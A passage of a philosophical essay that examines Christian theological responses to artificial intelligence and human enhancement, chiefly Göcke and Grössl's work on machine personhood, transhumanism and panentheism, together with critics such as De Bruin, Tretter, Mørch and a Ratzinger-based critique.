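Göcke and Grössl's theology of AI is mostly conditional. If theologians had to accept some machines as self-conscious life, they would have to revise their understanding of creation and say whether, and in what role, AI could take part in God's work of salvation. They would also have to say whether the community of believers could admit it. Göcke and Grössl ask whether machines could live in loving communion with God and with people, and whether they could give or receive blessings and even sacraments, but do not answer these questions.

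It is unclear how much theologians would have to revise. Human beings are unique in the picture that Göcke and Grössl summarise, but Christians have traditionally also believed in angels, who have intellect and will but no bodies. The tradition therefore already allows for persons who are not human. A theologian could keep the idea that God wants free creatures to choose communion with him, and count some machines among those creatures.

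The harder problems concern the Christian teaching that God became human and that Christ died for human sins. Theologians would have to decide whether these acts also help a machine that has sinned, or whether a machine could sin at all.

For comparison, Göcke and Grössl cite Göcke's 2014 essay "Vom Wesen und Nutzen der Exotheologie" ("On the Nature and Use of Exotheology"), on similar questions about what extraterrestrial life would mean for Christian faith. The parallel is helpful because intelligent aliens would raise the question about salvation, namely whether Christ's death on Earth was for them too, without most of the doubts about consciousness that artificial intelligence raises. If aliens had evolved, felt pain and buried their dead, few people would suspect them of being mere imitations.

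The parallel with aliens is imperfect because human engineers would have made the machines. If a machine were a person, its makers might have duties to it like those of parents, and they would have to ask whether they should have made it at all.

Göcke and Grössl add a thought experiment meant to be useful even if there are insufficient grounds for regarding AI as rational and self-conscious. In it, someone concludes that a machine could perform the tasks of a priest. Since the machine has no biological sex or natural sexual preferences, it would follow that neither a biological sex nor particular sexual preferences are necessary for the priesthood. This matters especially to Catholics, whose Church ordains only men.

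The inference is valid, since a single priest who lacked a feature would show that the feature is not necessary. But someone who is sure that only men can be priests can just as easily conclude that the machine is not a priest, however well it preaches. She might also say that the rule concerns only which human beings can be priests, and so does not apply to machines. And an actor who reads out the marriage service does not marry the couple, so a machine that performs a priest's tasks may likewise not be a priest.

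So the thought experiment gives no independent reason to ordain machines or women. It is more useful for finding out what people think a priest is for. If someone would accept a sexless machine as a priest but not a woman, it would be fair to ask why.

### Other Christian answers

The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture take a firmer view in *Antiqua et nova*, their January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence. They describe AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. On their account, human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives in relationships and is open to truth and goodness, whereas AI performs tasks. They hold that, of the two, only the human being is truly a moral agent, so better performance would not bring a machine any closer to being a person. Göcke and Grössl, by contrast, leave room for arguments to change theologians'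 minds.

The note also warns that comparing AI too closely with human intelligence encourages people to value one another for what they can do, when a person's worth does not depend on particular skills. This is relevant to Kant's criterion, because newborn babies can't give themselves the moral law and yet are not mere things. That is a good objection to making autonomy a necessary condition for dignity. It does not exclude machines, though, because the fact that a baby has dignity without any special abilities does not imply that a machine with those abilities would lack it.

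De Bruin (2025), in *Roland reflects on the implications of generative artificial intelligence on homo-digitalis*, argues that no computational system could ever become conscious. He argues against the theologian Dion Forster, who imagines an AI that is a "fellow theologian" and not just a theologian's tool. De Bruin relies on the philosopher David Bentley Hart, including a book in which Hart discusses the nature of mind with his dog, Roland. Hart believes that everything comes from consciousness, which does not itself emerge from anything and is another name for God.

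De Bruin attributes three mistakes to people who expect conscious machines. The first, which Hart calls the pleonastic fallacy, is to think that enough small quantitative steps will cross an infinite qualitative gap, as if more computation could eventually turn physical events into experience. The second is to treat behaviour that normally goes with personhood, such as writing poetry or sounding sympathetic, as proof of personhood. The third is to project their own agency onto a device, like someone who thinks that an abacus understands addition.

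The point about behaviour is fair, at least against Forster. By De Bruin's account, Forster would reconsider the boundaries of moral personhood once people could no longer detect the machines' inadequacies. De Bruin supports the point with John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating its symbols. People outside may think he understands the language, but he doesn't. The example shows that convincing answers don't prove understanding, although some of Searle's critics reply that the whole system might understand even if the man does not.

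The comparison with an abacus is less persuasive. An abacus does nothing until someone moves the beads, and its user knows what each move means. Roland says that the only minds involved in programs like Deep Blue were the programmers', which is reasonable for a machine full of expert chess knowledge. This fits AlphaGo less well, because it used some strategies that nobody had thought of before. Those strategies show that the programmers' intelligence does not fully explain AlphaGo's play, though they do not show that AlphaGo had a mind.

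The argument about the infinite gap faces the difficulty that Chalmers raised about neurons, since a brain is also a physical system. Hart can reply that brains do not produce consciousness either, but then he needs to explain why consciousness is present in living things and must be absent from computers. De Bruin's other views make this harder to explain. He is willing to embrace the idea that rivers and trees are sentient, and wants to include mountains in communities of care. A mountain is no more alive than a computer, so "only organic beings" cannot be the reason for the difference.

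De Bruin also has practical worries that do not depend on Hart's metaphysics. He thinks that welcoming robots as persons would distract people from animals, the natural world and the hidden human labour behind AI. Data centres use a great deal of energy, and he fears that people would put the machines' needs before those of the environment and marginalised communities. These are reasons for caution about where people direct their concern, but they could not show that a machine was not a person, and if it were one, ignoring it would also do harm.

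Tretter (2024), in *What Is the Afterlife Like for Robots?*, reaches a much more welcoming conclusion without appealing to consciousness. He considers whether robots have the abilities that matter theologically or might have something like spiritual intelligence, and finds that neither approach gives a clear answer. He turns instead to Paul and Augustine, who taught that all creation is sinful and longs for completion. He argues that Christians who hope for the completion of everything would be inconsistent if they left out robots.

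Tretter defines an afterlife as a state that God brings about, in which creation overcomes its earthly flaws and is complete. He takes the idea from the Lutheran theologian Wilfried Härle, who distinguishes completion from perfection. In Härle's view, only God is perfect, but a completed creature can fulfil its purpose without hindrance. Tretter then looks for images of this in television science fiction, including the robot Bender in *Futurama*.

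Tretter's premises seem to give toasters and garden sheds an afterlife too, since they are also part of creation in this broad sense. A Christian could avoid this by saying that God will complete creation as a whole without preserving every object in it. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not answer Göcke and Grössl's question. Tretter deliberately avoids asking about the salvation of robots, and his definition of a robot includes simple industrial machines such as welding arms, which could have a place in the completed creation without being able to believe in God or join a church.

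## Whether Christians may use technology to improve human beings

Göcke is more definite about changing human beings than about making artificial ones. In "Christian Cyborgs" (2017) he asks whether Christians should endorse transhumanism, and he broadly answers yes. The paper's abstract gives the argument in four steps:

1. Before judging transhumanism, Christians need to be clear about what it claims.
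2. Nothing in the Christian faith contradicts the transhumanist agenda, so Christians can in principle fully endorse it.
3. Given certain plausible moral assumptions, Christians should endorse a moderate enhancement of human nature.
4. Even cyborgs who never died a natural death would make no difference to the Christian hope of immortality in the presence of God.

The second step applies to the whole agenda, but the third supports only moderate enhancement. A Christian could therefore accept the paper's argument and believe that her faith allows an implanted magnetic sense, yet see no good reason to get one.

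Christian teaching about human nature is the obvious place to look for a contradiction with transhumanism. In a note to his 2019 essay *Panentheism, Transhumanism, and the Problem of Evil*, Göcke distinguishes people's biological nature from their metaphysical nature, which includes autonomy and self-consciousness and which they could have had with quite different bodies. Transhumanists, he says, intend to change only the biology. If God made people so that they could freely choose communion with him, a new hip or a better memory does not interfere with that purpose. The note refers readers back to "Christian Cyborgs" for more on transhumanism.

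The distinction is reasonable, but changing a person's biology can also damage their autonomy. A drug that made soldiers unable to question an order would act only on their brains but still take away some of their freedom. Johannes Grössl's test for tolerable enhancements would presumably rule it out, because it damages moral agency. According to Göcke and Meier-Hamidi's summary of his chapter in *Designobjekt Mensch*, Grössl also thinks that Christian anthropology is mainly about forming a character in this life that matters for the next. That view might count against a pill that made people patient overnight, but hardly against better hearing.

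Katharina Klöcker, in the same volume, rejects the kind of natural-law ethics that derives commands and prohibitions from human nature. She thinks the important thing about human beings is that they are autonomous co-creators of themselves. This helps Göcke's case, but she also thinks that autonomous people have to come to terms with things they did not choose. She fears that a radical attempt to overcome chance would make the human subject disappear and leave a biological puppet. This fear seems exaggerated when applied to moderate enhancement, since someone with an excellent memory still did not choose her parents, her mother tongue or her neighbours.

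### Very long lives and digital ones

Göcke's claim about cyborgs is easier to defend than it sounds. A cyborg who never dies naturally can still die in an accident, and physicists do not expect the universe to support life for ever. Christians also hope for the presence of God, and a million years of ordinary life would not amount to that. Christian hope does not require everyone to die first, either. Paul told the Corinthians that some believers would still be alive when Christ returned, and that God would transform them too. An immortal cyborg would be in the same position as those believers.

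A cyborg who lived for thousands of years might be putting off something better, since Paul also wrote that he would rather depart and be with Christ. But ordinary medicine delays this too, and few Christians object to it. Catholic teaching lets patients refuse burdensome treatment, so presumably a tired cyborg could refuse new parts.

Ron Cole-Turner raises a better objection in his chapter. According to Göcke and Meier-Hamidi, he says that transhumanists want to extend and improve the self they already have, while Christians traditionally hope to let go of the earthly self and receive a new one. Someone who replaced her organs for centuries out of terror of death might never learn to let go. But this objection concerns her motives, and someone else might want the same organs to finish raising an orphaned grandchild.

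The argument about hope also applies to a digital life. If an upload is not the same person as the original, the original has died, and Christians can hope for her resurrection as they would for anyone else's. If it is the same person, she can still die when the computers fail. In neither case has technology made God's promise unnecessary. The argument about human nature is harder to apply, because Göcke's claim that people could be autonomous in a different body does not imply that they could be autonomous without one.

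*Enhancing the Imago Dei*, an article in *Christian Bioethics*, supports moderate enhancement but rejects uploading. It argues that embodiment, with its vulnerability and finitude, is essential to human nature, which is why Christians believe in bodily resurrection. The point about embodiment is serious, but the point about vulnerability conflicts with Paul's claim that the resurrected body will be imperishable. If vulnerability were essential to being human, the resurrected would not be human. Jennifer Jeanine Thweatt, who also defends the fragile body, even treats the risen body of Jesus as a model of posthuman embodiment.

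### Sharper hearing, a new sense and 800 years

Three examples suggest that the moderate transhumanist's line between quantitative and qualitative change is hard to draw and does not track what matters most.

The first is hearing. Young people can hear sounds of up to about 20,000 hertz. An implant that let a woman hear fainter sounds within that range would clearly be a quantitative change. If it extended the range to 100,000 hertz, she could hear bats. No human being has ever heard those pitches, but she would still only be hearing more, so a change can be quantitative and still cross a biological limit.

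An implant that gave a woman a magnetic sense of north would seem to be a clear case of a new ability. But suppose it instead played a quiet hum whenever she faced north. She would learn the same fact through her ordinary hearing, as a hiker learns it from a compass. It would be odd if the hum were legitimate and the new sensation wrong when both only helped her find her way home.

Living for 800 years would change a person's life far more than the magnetic sense would, even though it seems to be a quantitative change, since people already have a lifespan and this would extend it. A couple who married at thirty would be promising to stay together for 770 years. They might forget their children's childhoods entirely and live alongside some thirty generations of descendants. Still, a Christian who reads Genesis literally can't call such a lifespan inhuman, because Methuselah lives to 969.

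One could drop the line and rely instead on Göcke's distinction between biological and metaphysical nature. All three people would remain autonomous and self-conscious, so all three changes would be acceptable in principle. But this would also allow many changes that Göcke's moderate thesis excludes. The limit is also challenged by a transhumanist argument that Göcke reports in the 2019 essay. On this argument, the human body is an accidental product of evolution and will go on changing anyway, so there is no fixed and intrinsically valuable human body to protect. If that is right, it is unclear why anyone should stop at quantitative changes.

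The argument is not convincing as it stands, because things such as coral reefs can be accidental and changeable and still be worth protecting. But rejecting it does not justify the quantitative line. The best reason for the line may be caution, since doctors know more about improving an existing ability than about adding a new one. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it would also count against the 800 years, since nobody knows what living that long would do to a person.

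### The case from well-being

In his 2018 chapter, Göcke holds that the objections to moderate transhumanism are not fully convincing. If he is right, this shows only that enhancement is permissible. Recommending it requires a positive reason, which he finds at least in a utilitarian ethics of well-being.

In the 2019 essay, Göcke gives a reason of this kind on behalf of transhumanists. He starts from the obligation to help people who suffer from disease. Medicine already improves well-being by technical means, and nobody has clearly defined a normal level of well-being that is enough for a good life. So there is no upper limit, and people should raise well-being as far as they can, provided that this is feasible, all things considered, and violates no other moral principle. His second reason concerns freedom. People without musical talent can enjoy the values of music only to a limited degree,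 and technology might let them pursue goals that their bodies now put out of reach.

The step from curing to improving is too quick. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. Likewise, relieving agony can differ from making a cheerful person more cheerful even without a precise standard of normal well-being. Many people think both are good but only the first is urgent.

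Utilitarians can support enhancement because they think more well-being is better whatever its source, but their view gives no reason to keep enhancement moderate. If a magnetic sense would make people happier than a better memory, a utilitarian should prefer the magnetic sense. Catholics would also find it hard to rely on utilitarianism, since John Paul II's *Veritatis splendor* (1993) rejected the view that consequences alone decide whether an act is right. Göcke's "at least" means he does not say that Christians must be utilitarians. But those who are not would need another moral basis for the recommendation, such as love of neighbour, which seems to favour treating the sick before improving the healthy.

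### Enhancement as a duty

In the 2019 essay Göcke argues that panentheism leads to transhumanism. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ultimately only God exists, and everything else exists as part of God.
2. So the history of the world is the life of God.
3. If human beings have free will, they can influence history, so they are responsible for how God's life develops.
4. The purpose of the world is to realise the good and the beautiful wherever possible.
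5. Science can increase the well-being of sentient creatures and the range of goals that rational agents can pursue, and both are good.
6. So people should use science to improve themselves and the world around them.

Göcke also denies that God and the world are identical. To tell them apart, he takes from Krause a distinction between God-as-such, the one infinite being considered as a whole, and God-in-Himself, the same being considered as the ground of the world. The world is in God-as-such but distinct from God-in-Himself. A ground in this sense is not a cause, because a cause would be separate from its effect. As a rough comparison, a smile exists because of a face but is not a separate object.

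Göcke accepts the surprising consequences of this. When a person knows something, God knows it, so "A knows B" means that God-as-A knows God-as-B. Scientific progress is therefore a way God becomes aware of himself.

The moral argument depends mostly on the last three steps, which an atheist could accept. If relieving suffering is good and science can do it, there is already a reason to use science. Göcke thinks that panentheism adds a larger meaning, because improving the world then contributes to the life of God. But panentheism also makes the third step harder to understand. In a note, Göcke says that it entails existence monism, the doctrine that exactly one concrete thing exists. If that thing is God, it is hard to see how there could be anyone else to bear responsibility.

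Göcke uses the same picture to answer the problem of evil. The usual argument is that a perfectly good and all-powerful God who created the world from nothing, and could intervene in it, would not allow so much pointless suffering. He replies that the God of panentheism does not fit this description. Chance and freedom belong to God's essence and bring with them the possibility of evil, so God cannot remove that possibility. This leaves people with the practical task of living so that evil is overcome "on a cosmic scale" and is no longer part of God.

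This explains why evil is possible, but not why there is so much of it. A world could contain chance and freedom but no childhood leukaemia. And if chance and freedom always make evil possible, people could at best live in a world where evil happened not to occur. Göcke leaves open whether the cosmos will ever reach that state.

The larger difficulty is that enhancement does not help people who have already died. If technology ended all evil in the year 3000, it would do nothing for a girl who died of plague in 1349, and if history is the life of God, her suffering would still be part of that life. Christians hope that God will raise her from the dead, and enhancing later generations would not fulfil that hope.

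Overcoming evil also can't mean abolishing pain altogether, if Göcke is to be consistent with his 2021 article with Anna Sindermann.

The duty does not contradict the earlier claim that Christians may accept enhancement, since people may do whatever they ought to do. "Christian Cyborgs" already contains a conditional "should". But the 2019 essay describes a much more ambitious transhumanism, whose supporters demand the use of everything scientifically possible to change human biology and want people to go beyond their biological nature and design themselves. That sounds more like the radical thesis of 2018 than the moderate one. The proviso about other moral principles might restrict it, but the argument from panentheism does not limit people to quantitative changes.

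### Panentheism and creation from nothing

The two texts also differ in how much they would change Christian belief. *Christian transhumanism and transhumanist Christianity* (2024) distinguishes making transhumanists more religious from changing how Christians understand their faith and mission. "Christian Cyborgs" requires no change, but the 2019 essay requires a considerable one. Christians have traditionally taught that God created the world from nothing, whereas Göcke says that on panentheism "the world is not created at all" but is part of the eternal divine being.

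He counts this as an advantage, because panentheists need not explain what creation from nothing means. He also prefers panentheism to every alternative because he thinks an infinite being could have nothing outside it, and because panentheism makes better sense of a world in which, as the sciences suggest, everything is connected. Neither reason is decisive. The set of even numbers is infinite but doesn't include the odd numbers, so Göcke needs a special sense of "infinite" in which nothing can lie outside an infinite being. And a God distinct from the world could presumably have made a world whose parts were all connected.

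In a note, Göcke responds to Philip Clayton's view that panentheism and creation from nothing are compatible. He agrees only if creation means that God freely transforms himself, rather than making a world separate from the divine being. This is very close to a view that the Catholic Church has condemned. The First Vatican Council (1870) taught that God produced the whole substance of the world from nothing. It rejected the claims that the divine essence becomes all things by developing itself and that God and all things have one and the same substance. Göcke could reply that he distinguishes the world from God-in-Himself, but he calls this distinction epistemological, meaning that it depends on how people consider God, and the Council was surely talking about how things are.

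A Catholic who holds to the traditional doctrine therefore cannot use the 2019 argument for a duty to enhance. This does not show that panentheism is false, and Christians in other churches may have more room to adopt it. "Christian Cyborgs" does not rely on panentheism, so its argument that enhancement is permissible is unaffected.

### Salvation by technology

The theologian Michael Agerbo Mørch argues against that permission in *Is Moderate Transhumanism Compatible with Christian Faith?*. He thinks Göcke can treat transhumanist goals as irrelevant to Christian hope only by separating creation from eschatology, the Christian teaching about the final destiny of people and the world, and he calls this separation dualistic. He argues that transhumanism inherently contains its own stories of salvation and the end of history, and that these conflict with Christianity.

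Some versions of transhumanism do. Mørch (2026), in *Når vi forbindes med kunstig intelligens, bliver alting godt* ("When We Are Connected with Artificial Intelligence, Everything Will Be Fine"), criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who divides history into six epochs, with people merging with their technology in the fifth and intelligence spreading through the universe in the sixth. In the special issue that Göcke and Grössl introduced, Tristan Samuel Dittrich contrasts the transhumanist view that human beings can produce a fulfilled life themselves with the Christian view that redemption is communion with God, which they can only receive as a gift.

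But a person can use a technology without believing what its enthusiasts say about it. A woman who takes a drug to improve her memory need not think that humans will eventually merge with machines. The best reply in "Christian Cyborgs" is that moderate transhumanism is a view about what people may do to their bodies, and that no such change could provide or prevent the presence of God. Treating bodily improvement and God's presence as different goods does not by itself amount to dualism.

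Mørch still has a point about irrelevance. One thing can be relevant to another without being able to replace it. A happy marriage does not replace communion with God, but Christian theologians have said a great deal about marriage. Christians also hope for the renewal of this creation and the resurrection of these bodies, so what people do to them in the meantime seems to matter. Catholic theologians evidently think so, since the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a document on Christian anthropology, focuses on the challenges of trans- and posthumanism.

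Göcke's later writing makes the reply harder to maintain. In a 2019 essay, he says that transhumanism is more than an ethical agenda because it involves a stance on the future of the whole history of the world, which is close to Mørch's premise. He also gives technology a part in overcoming evil, which sounds a lot like a story of salvation. The charge of dualism does not fit this essay, in which God's life and the world's history are the same thing. But Göcke cannot use the essay to answer that charge and still say that transhumanist goals have no bearing on Christian hope. In 2021, Göcke and Grössl asked whether technology might hold the key to human redemption, and left the question open.

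### Ratzinger and the self-made human being

*Transhumanism and Christianity* (2020) disputes the values behind enhancement and critically analyses Göcke's main arguments. It draws on Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, and his criticism of the modern idea of freedom, which it connects with the technological "new man". In the essay "Truth and Freedom", Ratzinger objects to the wish to depend on nothing and nobody. He says that human beings exist from, with and for others, as an unborn child shows most plainly. The article then contrasts the posthuman with Ratzinger's picture of Christ as the "man of the future".

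This criticism applies best to the 2019 essay's second reason for enhancement, that technology lets people choose from more goals. More options are not always better, and somebody who could redesign herself every year might never commit to anything. The criticism is also a good one against the ideal of the self-determined designer when parents alter an embryo, since the child does not design anything.

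The objection has less force against the reason from well-being. Someone might want sharper hearing so that she can follow her grandchildren's conversation at dinner. This would involve her more with other people, and she would depend on an engineer and a surgeon to get it. Göcke could add that the self in his panentheism is about as far from independent as possible, because everything is connected to everything else and to God. This is a fair reply, though it again relies on a metaphysics that Ratzinger's Church has good reason to reject.

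Göcke does not appear to have answered either critic in print. He and Grössl cited "Christian Cyborgs" in 2021, a year after the Ratzingerian critique, but did not mention the critique.
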